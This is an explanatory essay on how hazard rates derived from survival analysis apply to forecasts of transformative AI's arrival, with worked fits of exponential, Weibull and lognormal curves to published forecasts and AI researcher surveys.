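# Hazard rates implied by AI timeline distributions

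## What a hazard rate says about a forecast

A hazard rate is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment, given that it has not yet occurred. Actuaries use hazard rates to price life insurance, engineers use them to set warranty periods, and medical statisticians use them to follow patients after treatment. Survival analysis, the theory behind these uses, applies to the time until any event that can happen only once. It therefore applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

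Forecasters tend to publish a median year, or a few percentages with dates. These numbers summarize a timeline distribution, a probability distribution over the date of AI's arrival, which is usually wide. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in Forethought's newsletter, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) looked at a set of leading estimates from 2023 and found that every one took at least fifty years to go from a 10% chance of arrival to a 90% chance. With forecasts this wide, the median year may well pass without AI arriving. If it does, the hazard rate gives the chance of arrival in the following year, and it can be calculated from the original distribution.

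For example, a forecaster might assign a 50% chance to transformative AI arriving within 10 years of the forecast date and a 90% chance to it arriving within 40.

### From the waiting time to the hazard

Let T be the number of years until transformative AI arrives. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that T is at most t, so the example forecast has F(10) = 0.5 and F(40) = 0.9. The survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by time t, so S(10) = 0.5 and S(40) = 0.1. The term "survival" comes from medicine and implies nothing here about whether people survive. The density f(t) is the slope of F, which equals −S′(t). For a short time Δ, f(t)Δ is roughly the chance, as seen from today, that transformative AI arrives between t and t + Δ.

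The hazard changes the point of view from today to time t. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* derives it from conditional probability. The chance of arrival between t and t + Δ is S(t) − S(t + Δ). Someone who has reached t without an arrival must divide this by S(t), because the futures in which it came earlier have dropped out:

P(arrival between t and t + Δ, given none before t) = [S(t) − S(t + Δ)] / S(t)

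Dividing by Δ turns the chance into a rate, and letting Δ shrink to zero gives

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The right-hand side of the first equality is also minus the slope of the logarithm of S. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t therefore gives the cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t), and turning that round gives the formula on which most later calculations depend:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

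Any one of f, S, h and H determines the other three. A forecaster's curve of arrival probabilities therefore implies a hazard for every future year, even if she has never thought about it.

The hazard is a rate per year and not a probability, and it can exceed 1. For most purposes the more convenient number is the annual conditional probability, the chance of arrival within the next year given none so far:

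q(t) = 1 − S(t + 1) / S(t)

If the annual hazard rate stays at h through a year, the probability of arrival during that year, given no earlier arrival, is 1 − exp(−h). This is always less than h because the hazard applies only to futures in which arrival hasn't happened yet, and their share shrinks during the year. A hazard of 0.05 gives an annual probability of 4.9%, and a hazard of 0.10 gives 9.5%. At the levels most timeline forecasts imply, the gap is smaller than the rounding in the forecasts. It matters for forecasters who expect arrival very soon, since a hazard of 0.5 gives 39% and a hazard of 2 gives 86%.

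### The constant hazard as a benchmark

The simplest case is a constant hazard h, which gives the exponential distribution, S(t) = exp(−ht). No other continuous distribution has a constant hazard. Radioactive decay follows this distribution. Steve Simon's *Interpreting the Shapes of Hazard Functions in Survival Analysis* gives the example of radon, which loses about 17% of its atoms each day (a hazard of 0.186 per day). After two weeks about 7% of the gas remains, and it still loses about 17% of its atoms each day.

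An exponentially distributed wait is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to be. The textbook chapter contrasts a fuse, which blows when a power surge happens to come, with a candle that burns for about five hours. A fuse that has lasted a year is as good as new, while a candle that has burned for four hours has about an hour left. Someone with an exponential forecast for transformative AI treats its arrival like the fuse blowing. If ten years passed without it, her median would still be the same number of years away.

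The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, which makes it a useful baseline for other forecasts. If it gives a 50% chance within 10 years, its hazard is ln 2 / 10, or 0.069 per year, which is a 6.7% chance each year. Over 40 years, that adds up to 93.75%. The example forecast also gives 50% by year 10 but only 90% by year 40, so its hazard must be lower on average after year 10. Its cumulative hazard is 0.693 at year 10 and 2.303 at year 40, so its average hazard is 0.069 per year over the first decade and 0.054 per year, or a 5.2% annual chance, over the next thirty years. These two points don't determine how the hazard changes within each period.

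### Falling density, rising hazard

The hazard rate can keep rising after the density curve peaks, and it can rise even when the density is flat. Suppose a forecaster is certain that arrival will come within ten years and thinks each year equally likely. The chance of arrival in year one is 1 in 10. If nothing has arrived in the earlier years, the chance is 1 in 5 in year six, and arrival is certain in year ten.

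The density can even fall while the hazard rises. Simon gives the example of a Weibull lifetime curve with a hazard of 0.031 at age 20 and 0.047 at age 40. The density for the same curve works out to 0.021 at age 20 and 0.014 at age 40. Fewer people die around 40 than around 20 because fewer are still alive, but the risk for those survivors is about 50% higher.

How fast must the density fall before the hazard falls with it? Taking logarithms of h = f/S and differentiating gives

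h′/h = f′/f + h

The proportional growth rate of the hazard equals that of the density plus the hazard itself. At age 40 in Simon's example, the density is shrinking by 3.2% a year and the hazard is 4.7% a year, so the hazard is still growing by about 1.5% a year. In an exponential distribution, the density shrinks at a rate equal to the hazard, so the hazard stays constant. A forecast with a long right-hand tail has a falling hazard only where its density shrinks at a rate greater than the hazard.

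### A forecast split by presidential term

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, discussed in Ord's essay, can serve as an example. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and many people regard him as a leading voice for short timelines. To show how broad even his forecast is, Ord divided it by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

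Ord labels these percentages "transformative AI", but the distribution is for what Kokotajlo and his colleagues call top-expert-dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own threshold for transformative AI is a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Such an AI might come soon after Kokotajlo's milestone or years later. The hazards below apply only to Kokotajlo's milestone.

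The conditional chance for each term is its percentage divided by the probability still left at the start of the term. This is 35/72, or 49%, for the 2029 to 2033 term and 13/37, or 35%, for the 2033 to 2037 term. The chance therefore rises from 28% to 49%, then falls to 35%.

Part of that rise, however, comes from comparing periods of different lengths. The forecast dates from January 2026 and the current term ends in January 2029, so the current term covers three years and each of the others covers four. Spreading each period's survival ratio evenly over its years gives comparable annual chances: 1 − 0.72^(1/3) for the current term and 1 − (37/72)^(1/4) for the next.

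| Period | Chance of arrival, as seen from January 2026 | The same, in percentage points per year | Chance of arrival if none before the period | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 9.3 | 28% | 10.4% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 8.8 | 49% | 15.3% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 3.3 | 35% | 10.3% |

After the correction, the conditional chance still rises and then falls, though it rises less than the raw 28% and 49% suggest. Counting from March 2026, when Ord published, would raise the 10.4% to 10.9% and change nothing else. The table also illustrates the point about densities with a real forecast. Between the current term and the next, the probability per year falls from 9.3 points to 8.8, while the conditional chance per year rises by half.

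*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gives his median in January 2026 as December 2030. That date divides the 2029–2033 term nearly in half, with an annual chance of about 17% before it and 13% after it. The hazard is therefore highest around 2029 and 2030, whereas Ord gives 2028 as the single most likely year. Ord also puts the date by which Kokotajlo is 90% sure of arrival somewhere after 2050. At least 10 of the 24 percentage points of probability left in January 2037 must therefore remain in January 2050. If no such system has arrived by 2037, the annual chance over those thirteen years thus averages at most 6.5%, less than half the rate for 2029 and 2030.

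Funders and planners want the hazard because it gives the chance that money or work planned for a later year will come too late. If top-expert AI does not exist when a four-year project starts in January 2029, these numbers give a 49% chance that it arrives before the project ends. Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have real impact. His forecast gave a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

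### Whose hazard it is

Survival analysis developed around things that exist in large numbers. According to the textbook chapter, a light bulb's survival function can be read as either the chance that one bulb still works at time t or the share of a large batch that does. An engineer can therefore check the chance for one bulb by testing a batch. Likewise, the 17% chance that a radon atom decays in a given day is a property of radon that anyone with a detector can measure.

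Transformative AI arrives once or not at all, so there is no batch of cases from which to measure its hazard rate. A hazard rate taken from a forecast describes the forecaster's beliefs. If Kokotajlo's hazard rate falls after 2033, it is probably because he would take a long wait as evidence that the problem is harder than he had thought. The fall does not mean that he expects AI research to slow down in that year. With a radon atom, we learn nothing comparable from seeing it last another week.

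Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report by Tom Davidson, is unusually explicit that its probabilities represent "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Davidson asks what probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be reasonable in 2021 for someone who had been isolated since 1956 and was told once a year how many researchers and how much computing power AI research had used, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He built his answer from the chance of AGI in each year given none before it. His central estimate, as Epoch AI reports it, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 given none so far. That is roughly half a percent a year, about a twentieth of the rate in the first line of the table above. The two figures concern different milestones and come five years apart, but much of the gap also comes from how little information Davidson's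 isolated forecaster has.

A hazard calculated directly from a timeline distribution assumes even less news than that. It is the belief the forecaster would hold at a future date if they had learned only that nothing had arrived by then. Real forecasters also learn other things. If Kokotajlo had learned only that no top-expert AI appeared between January and April 2026, his median should have moved later by a month or two. Instead, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected. Seven months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) went further. It cited an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire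 human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The 10%, 15% and 10% in the table are still the correct hazards for Kokotajlo's January forecast, but he no longer holds that forecast.

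## From a published forecast to a full probability curve

Kokotajlo's forecast included a probability for each presidential term, which simple division turned into rough hazards. When a forecaster publishes only a median year, perhaps with a 10% or 90% date, someone else has to fill in most of the survival curve. The usual procedure is to identify the event being forecast, choose a start date, convert the forecast dates to years from that start, pick a family of curves, and solve for the one that passes through those points.

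If the forecaster in the running example (50% within 10 years, 90% within 40) makes her forecast in October 2026, her 50% date is October 2036 and her 90% date is October 2066.

### The event and the wording of the question

Small changes in the definition of the event can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. The 2023 survey's median year was 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two should arrive at about the same time. Adamczewski (2024) notes this gap in *How should we analyse survey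 forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the data. If the hazard is constant from 2023, the first median implies a 2.8% chance each year and the second 0.7%.

The gap has narrowed a little since then. The survey's latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, has medians of 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A hazard rate calculated from the answers to that question therefore leaves out the chance that a war or a collapse in funding delays AI.

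AI Impacts also asks about each milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents give the year by which they think it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half give its probability by certain years. Since respondents get one form or the other at random and keep it throughout, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, differences between the groups mostly reflect the question. The median answers about tasks in 2023, from Adamczewski's tables, can be turned into average hazards without fitting any curve:

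| What the survey fixed | Median answers | Average annual conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 50 | 2.1% up to year 5, then 3.8% to year 20 and 5.2% to year 50 |
| The years | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 | 1.0% up to year 10, then 2.5% to year 20 and 1.7% to year 40 |

With fixed probabilities, the hazard rises throughout, while with fixed years it is lower and falls again after year 20. Each entry is a median of many people's answers, so possibly no respondent holds either set of views. Still, the same population of researchers can appear to expect either a rising hazard or one that peaks early for the same milestone.

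### Solving for the curve

The Weibull family, common in engineering, shows how the solving works. Its cumulative hazard is H(t) = (t/λ)^k, where the shape k governs whether the hazard rises or falls, and the scale λ stretches the curve along the time axis. The example forecast's cumulative hazards, calculated earlier, are

H(10) = ln 2 = 0.693 and H(40) = ln 10 = 2.303

Dividing the second equation by the first removes λ and leaves 4^k = 3.32, so k = 0.866. Putting that back into either equation gives λ = 15.3 years.

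The lognormal family, which treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed, is just as easy to fit. The median sets the mean of that normal distribution to ln 10. Its standard deviation, σ, is ln(40/10)/1.28 = 1.08, because a normal distribution reaches 90% cumulative probability 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

Two points are enough because each family has two unknown parameters. In both families, and in the gamma family, the shape parameter alone sets the ratio of the wait until the 90% date to the wait until the median date. Each ratio above 1 corresponds to exactly one shape, and the other parameter then sets the length of the wait. The curve always matches both points exactly, so the match is no evidence that the family describes the forecaster's beliefs well.

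Any point on the curve that a forecaster didn't give depends on the choice of distribution family. The example forecaster gave no 10% date. The lognormal curve puts it 2.5 years away, and the Weibull puts it about 14 months away. If she had given a 10% date of, say, five years, neither curve would match it.

An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), shows how large the mismatch can be. One group of respondents, drawn from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, gave median dates of 2023 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 2048 for 50% and 2080 for 90%. These dates are 11, 36 and 68 years after 2012, the earliest year respondents could choose. A lognormal curve through the 50% and 90% dates puts the 10% date in 2031, eight years later than the group's answer.

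### Counting from 2026 or from 1956

Both fits above count time from the day of the forecast. Someone who thinks the record of AI research so far should affect the forecast might count from 1956 instead, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. Davidson's report, described above, starts there. The calendar dates of the example forecast stay the same, but October 2036 is now 80 years from the start and October 2066 is 110. Fitting the same two families to these numbers gives a quite different chance of arrival between October 2026 and October 2027, given none before:

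| Start date | 50% and 90% points | Lognormal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 10 and 40 years | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| October 1956 | 80 and 110 years | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The figures in the bottom row come from an easy mistake. A curve that starts in 1956 puts some of its probability before 2026 (30% for the lognormal and 34% for the Weibull), even though transformative AI did not arrive in those years. Removing that probability and scaling up the rest moves the median from 2036 to 2044 for the lognormal and to 2047 for the Weibull, so neither curve matches the original forecast of 50% by 2036.

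Her numbers already take into account that nothing had arrived by October 2026, so the equations must do so as well. With time counted from 1956, they are

S(80) / S(70) = 0.5 and S(110) / S(70) = 0.1

No lognormal, Weibull or gamma curve satisfies both. Their hazards can fall over time, but never faster than in inverse proportion to the number of years since the curve's start in 1956. The example forecast needs a slightly faster decline than that between 70 and 110 years after 1956. The closest these families can come is a hazard of 5.19 divided by the number of years since 1956, which gives exactly 50% by 2036, 90.4% by 2066, and 7.1% for the coming year.

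So the same two dates are compatible with anything from 1.7% to 9.0% for the coming year. The low end comes from starting a lognormal on the day of the forecast, because every lognormal has a hazard of zero at its start date. Refitting the curve each October with a new start date resets the hazard to zero each time. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so it is the only one for which the start date makes no difference, provided the calculation accounts for the years already passed.

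Publication delays cause a smaller version of the same problem, because the correct start date is when people answered. AI Impacts' respondents gave their 2042 median in December 2024, when it was about 18 years away. Counting from publication in September 2026 leaves about 16 years, which at a constant hazard raises the annual chance from 3.8% to 4.2%, even though no respondent changed their mind.

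### Three answers and a two-parameter curve

Each AI Impacts respondent gives three points for a milestone, and a two-parameter distribution such as the gamma generally can't fit all three exactly. Until Adamczewski's reanalysis, analysts of the survey fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Respondents entered only numbers and never saw the curves. Adamczewski notes that the earlier analysts gave no reason for choosing the gamma, though he knows of no strong argument for any other family.

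Adamczewski ranked the fits for questions with fixed probabilities from best to worst. The median fit was acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% the curve passed close to two of the respondent's answers and missed the third. The missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the median. In one case, the respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted gamma made it 99.98% likely. Adamczewski measures the error by the odds ratio, the odds in the fitted curve divided by the odds in the answer, which here is 777. An error that large at the median would turn an even chance into more than 99.8%.

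The cause was the loss function, the measure of error that the fitting procedure minimizes. The earlier analysts added up the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and those of the curve. At a 90% point, a curve can be too high by at most 10 percentage points, so the penalty is at most 0.1², or 0.01. Missing the median by 10 points, with 60% where the respondent said 50%, adds the same 0.01. Squared error therefore gives about the same penalty to a 1.5-fold change in odds at the median as to a change of several hundred times at the 90% point. When the gamma can't match all three answers, the fit can overshoot the 90% point with little penalty.

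Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For answers p and fitted probabilities p̂, this is

L = −Σ [p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

The term ln(1 − p̂) falls without limit as p̂ approaches 1, so the penalty for near-certainty is unbounded. For the respondent above, fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% adds 0.53 to the log loss, about 26 times the 0.02 added by fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with the log loss, the extreme odds ratios disappeared, though the curves still missed some of the answers.

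To match every answer, he replaced the gamma with interpolated curves, which pass through any number of points and are smooth and simple between them. The interpolation method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves and the rest of his code. Adding a third parameter to a standard family would probably not have been enough. He tried one such family, the generalized gamma, and concluded from many trials that it can't pass through every possible set of three points, though he has no proof.

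Switching the loss function hardly moved the survey's combined cumulative curve, and neither did switching to interpolated or Weibull curves for the individual respondents. In his analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, while the earlier method gives 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110 for tasks. The difference comes mainly from two other decisions he made: taking the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of their average, and merging the questions on tasks and occupations.

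Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why the poor fits had so little effect. He suggests that most of the individual fits were good enough that the bad ones did not matter. This is plausible for a cumulative curve, where an error in any one person's 90% point barely changes the average.

AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds of the survey. Portfolio's account of the round published in September 2026 does not mention how the answers were fitted. Even if AI Impacts used the code, it could have fitted either gamma or interpolated curves. Judging by the medians of 2042 and 2098, AI Impacts still seems to report tasks and occupations separately, against his advice. If the combined curve reaches 50% in 2042, its average hazard from late 2024 until then is ln 2 / 18, or 0.039 per year, whichever type of curve AI Impacts used.

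### Why the far end is fragile

A small error in a cumulative curve can cause a large error in the hazard late in a forecast, because the hazard has S in its denominator and S is small by then. Suppose a fitted curve has the correct slope but overstates F by one percentage point. At the median, S is 49% instead of 50%, which makes the hazard 2% too high. At the 90% date, S is 9% instead of 10%, which makes the hazard 11% too high. When the true F is 98%, the same error halves S and doubles the hazard.

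The two curves fitted to the example forecast from October 2026 both pass exactly through 50% at year 10 and 90% at year 40. At year 100, the lognormal has reached 98.3% and the Weibull 99.4%, a difference that would hardly show on a graph of F. But the lognormal's hazard that year is 0.023 per year, and the Weibull's is 0.044. The forecaster's answers fit both curves equally well, because she gave no date after the 90% one.

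Errors at the 90% point also change the hazard over the decades before it. The example forecast's average hazard from year 10 to year 40 is 0.054 per year. If a fit kept her median but put 99.98% at year 40, as the gamma did for the respondent above, the average would be 0.26, and the annual chance would rise from 5.2% to 23%. Smaller errors matter too. The exponential curve with her median reaches 93.75% at year 40, which is 3.75 points too high, and its hazard over those thirty years is 29% too high.

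A curve that passes through all of a forecaster's points therefore gives the correct average hazard between them, but the interpolation determines how the hazard changes within each interval. Adamczewski's finding about the combined curve is more reassuring for this century than for later ones. By the earlier method, the curve for tasks doesn't reach 80% until 2110. S stays above 20% until then, so a one-point error in F changes the hazard by about 5% at most, if the slope is right. However, he compared cumulative curves, and two curves with similar heights can have different slopes.

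Some answers make S zero, which leaves the hazard undefined. When the 2023 survey asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, more than a quarter of respondents answered 100%. Taken literally, that answer implies no hazard after 2073, because it gives no chance of reaching 2074 without the milestone. Rounding can cause the same problem even when the curve never reaches 1. As Adamczewski points out, standard number formats can store 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. A program that calculates S as 1 − F will then get zero, and its hazard will be an error message or a meaningless spike. Calculating S, or better ln S, directly from the curve's formula avoids this.

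## The lognormal: a hazard that rises and then falls

A lognormal waiting time can't be negative and has a long right tail, which suits a forecaster who knows that transformative AI has not arrived yet but thinks it might take a century. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that everyone's forecast should have roughly the same shape, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has described AI timelines as lognormal.

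There is also a theoretical reason to use the lognormal. According to a University at Buffalo reference page, many small independent effects produce a normal distribution when they add together and a lognormal one when they multiply. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of the result is normal. Engineers rely on this when a part fails by gradual damage. *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*, a guide from the statistical software company Minitab, describes damage that grows at each instant by a random proportion of its current size, as a fatigue crack in metal does.

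A forecaster can think about AI in the same way. Suppose her central guess is 10 years, but three unknowns (such as the difficulty of the remaining problems, the growth of computing power and the supply of good ideas) could each double or halve the wait. If all three go badly the wait is 80 years, and if all three go well it is 15 months. The most likely outcomes are 5 and 20 years. The possible waits are symmetric around 10 years in ratio, but not in years. This makes a lognormal reasonable but doesn't show that it is right, because the argument for a lognormal assumes many small unknowns instead of three large ones, and delays that happen one after another add instead of multiplying.

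### The formula

The curve's two parameters, μ and σ, are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, and the median wait is exp(μ). For any time t, let

z = (ln t − μ) / σ

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which ln t exceeds its mean. In the example forecast, μ = ln 10 and σ = 1.08, so z is 0 at year 10 and 1.28 at year 40.

Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) and Φ for its cumulative probability. The chance of no arrival by time t is S(t) = 1 − Φ(z). As t increases, z grows at a rate of 1/(σt) per year, so the density of the waiting time is φ(z)/(σt). Dividing the density by S(t) gives the hazard:

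h(t) = φ(z) / (σ t [1 − Φ(z)])

It helps to separate this into two factors. Statisticians call φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] the inverse Mills ratio, written here as R(z). It is the hazard of the normal distribution itself, and it rises steadily with z. The lognormal hazard is then

h(t) = R(z) / (σt)

The numerator and denominator both rise with time, so the hazard rises or falls depending on which is growing proportionally faster.

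### Why there is exactly one peak

The slope of the bell curve is φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Differentiating R with this rule gives R′(z) = R(z)[R(z) − z], so R grows in proportion at the rate R(z) − z. Each unit of ln t adds 1/σ to z. Taking the logarithm of h and differentiating with respect to ln t therefore gives

t h′(t) / h(t) = [R(z) − z]/σ − 1

The left side is the percentage change in the hazard for each 1% increase in the time waited. It is zero, and the hazard is level, when

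R(z) = z + σ

The hazard is rising when R(z) − z is greater than σ and falling when it is less. The hazard has exactly one peak if R(z) − z falls steadily from infinity to zero as z increases, because R(z) − z then equals σ exactly once.

If Z is a standard normal variable, R(z) is the average value of Z among cases where Z exceeds z, so R(z) − z is the average amount by which Z exceeds z in those cases. The variance of Z in the same cases is 1 − R(z)[R(z) − z], which equals 1 − R′(z). This variance is positive, so R′(z) is always less than 1, and R(z) − z always decreases as z increases.

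When z is very negative, R(z) is close to zero, so R(z) − z grows without limit. When z is large and positive, bounds on 1/R(z) derived in *Approximating Mills ratio* (Gasull and Utzet, 2013) put R(z) between z and z + 1/z, so R(z) − z shrinks to zero. The lognormal hazard therefore rises from zero to a single peak and then declines for every value of σ.

Gasull and Utzet also give a new proof that R curves upwards for all z above zero, which M. R. Sampford and L. R. Shenton each proved in the 1950s. That result alone would be enough for narrow forecasts, because a slope that rises towards 1 stays below 1. The variance argument is needed for wide forecasts because their peaks occur where z is negative.

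Engineers who used the lognormal sometimes overlooked this shape. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, argued that plots in some of the recent literature were incorrect or misleading. He derived an equation for the peak's location and showed that the peak occurs at a finite time for every σ. Gottfried (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on "On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution"*, took Sweet's main worry to be that modelers would overlook the rise and fall. Gottfried also warned people working with real data that high or low values of σ cause serious problems, even with perfect tables and exact calculations. Sweet replied that he had written for practitioners meeting the distribution for the first time in textbooks.

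A plot of the lognormal hazard can easily hide the rise or the fall. When σ is 0.25, the hazard is still rising at the 99.9th percentile, so a graph that stops there shows only a rise. When σ is 1.65 and the median is 12 years, the hazard peaks within the first year, so a graph covering a century seems to show only a fall.

### Where the peak is

At the median, z is 0 and R(0) is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the hazard peaks at the median when σ is about 0.80. It peaks after the median for a narrower forecast and before the median for a wider one.

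Forecasters rarely state a σ, but it can be calculated from their median and 90% dates. Since the 90% date is exp(1.28σ) times as far away as the median, a σ of 0.80 corresponds to a ratio of 2.8. If someone's median is 10 years away and their 90% date is more than about 28 years away, a lognormal fitted to those two dates has its highest hazard before the median.

| 90% date, as a multiple of the median wait | σ | Time of the hazard's peak, as a multiple of the median wait | Chance of arrival by the peak |
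|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 99.98% |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 87% |
| 2.8 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4.0 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 5.8 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 8.3 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 6% |

The hazard never peaks later than e (about 2.72) times the median. If the peak comes after the median, σ equals R(z) − z there. Since R(z) − z < 1/z, σz is less than 1, and the peak is at e^(σz) times the median.

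Most everyday uses of the lognormal are in the upper rows. The University at Buffalo page gives the example of a task that takes people 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, which makes σ 0.47 and the median 54 seconds. The hazard, meaning the rate at which people still working finish the task, rises until about 99 seconds, when 90% of people have finished. AI forecasts are mostly in the lower rows, where the rise is shorter than someone used to examples like this may expect.

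For the example forecast, solving R(z) = z + σ with σ = 1.08 gives z = −0.64, so the hazard peaks 5.0 years after the forecast. The peak hazard is 0.081 per year, which means a 7.8% chance of arrival in the year around the peak if it has not happened before that year. The density peaks earlier, at exp(μ − σ²), or 3.1 years.

After year 5, this forecaster should give AI a slightly lower chance of arriving in each year than in the year before, assuming it has not already arrived. Her hazard rate peaks well before the year she would give if asked for a single date.

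The height of the peak is easier to estimate than its date, because it depends less on the width of the forecast. As σ rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the 90% date moves from 3.6 to 6 times as far away as the median, and the peak moves from 0.6 of the median wait to 0.2. The peak hazard stays between 0.80 and 0.84 divided by the median wait. The exponential distribution with the same median has a constant hazard of 0.69 divided by the median wait.

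### A slow decline

After the peak, the hazard falls towards zero. When t is large, the numerator and denominator of φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] both shrink to nothing, so their ratio isn't obvious. L'Hôpital's rule replaces each with its slope. The slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z) and the slope of 1 − Φ(z) is −φ(z), so the ratio approaches z, and

h(t) ≈ z / (σt) = (ln t − μ) / (σ² t)

The logarithm in the numerator makes the decline slow. In the example forecast, the hazard at year 40 is still half its peak. It doesn't drop below 1% a year until about year 320, and the forecaster gives less than one chance in a thousand to a wait that long.

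The approximation is poor at the dates people usually care about. At year 100 it gives 0.020 per year in the example forecast, where the exact figure is 0.023, and at year 40 it is too low by more than a quarter. A better version comes from Pinelis (2015), in *Exact bounds on the inverse Mills ratio and its derivatives*, who proved that R(z) is less than z + √(2/π) for every positive z, and that the two are equal at zero. From the median onwards, then,

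h(t) ≈ (z + 0.80) / (σt)

This approximation is exact at the median and approaches exactness in the far future. In between, it is always too high, but by less than 20%, which is accurate enough for a pocket calculator estimate.

In the slope equation, R(z) is always greater than z, so a 1% increase in the wait never lowers the hazard by as much as 1%. Doubling the wait therefore always leaves more than half the hazard. This is why no lognormal counted from 1956 could match the example forecast, which needed a faster decline.

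It also means that the chance of arrival before the wait doubles keeps rising even while the annual chance falls. Someone with the example forecast gives arrival a 48% chance in the next 10 years after waiting 10, and a 73% chance in the next 40 after waiting 40. Her median remaining wait falls and then rises. It is 10 years at the start, 9.3 years after 5 years of waiting, 10.7 years after 10, and 19 years after 40.

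Some statisticians regard the decline to zero as a defect. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) concludes for this reason that the lognormal is "not suitable for survival or failure-time data". The complaint is fair for machines that wear out, because an old pump doesn't become safer with age. But Minitab reports that people have called the lognormal the most commonly used lifetime model for many high-technology applications, and it recommends the distribution for electronic components whose risk of failure falls after a certain age.

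The complaint has less force for AI forecasts, where nothing wears out and the hazard can fall because the forecaster learns from the wait. She has to decide whether a very long wait would teach her so much that the annual chance should approach zero. If not, she can use the modified lognormal from the 2025 paper, which has an extra parameter, κ, that shortens the tail. Its hazard still starts at zero, but it levels off at a constant when κ is 0.5 and eventually rises when κ is above 0.5.

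### Fitting Toby Ord's forecast

Ord's forecast is a good test of the lognormal because he has stated four points on it. In March 2026, his median for transformative AI, as he defines it, was 2038, about 12 years away, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. The fourth point is the chance of about 1 in 5 within 5 years that he used for his book.

A lognormal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of its median to its 10% date equals the ratio of its 90% date to its median. Ord's median is 4 times his 10% date, but his 90% date is 8.3 times his median, so no lognormal fits all three dates exactly. Fitting the median and the 10% date gives σ = 1.08, fitting the median and the 90% date gives σ = 1.65, and the average is 1.37.

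| | σ | By year 3 | By year 5 | By year 12 | By year 100 | Peak of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's stated chances | | 10% | about 20% | 50% | 90% | |
| Lognormal through the 10% date and median | 1.08 | 10% | 21% | 50% | 97.5% | 6.8% a year, at year 6.0 |
| Compromise | 1.37 | 16% | 26% | 50% | 94% | 6.9% a year, at year 2.6 |
| Lognormal through the median and 90% date | 1.65 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 8.4% a year, at year 1.0 |

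The compromise lognormal's hazard peaks at close to 7% a year in the autumn of 2028 and declines after that. The distribution misses three of Ord's four points by 4 to 6 percentage points. A lognormal can match both ends of his interval exactly, but only with a median of 17 years, which moves his median date from 2038 to 2043.

The hazard peaks at nearly the same height in all three fits, but the date of the peak ranges from spring 2027 with σ at 1.65 to early 2032 with σ at 1.08. The date matters more to someone deciding whether to start a project now.

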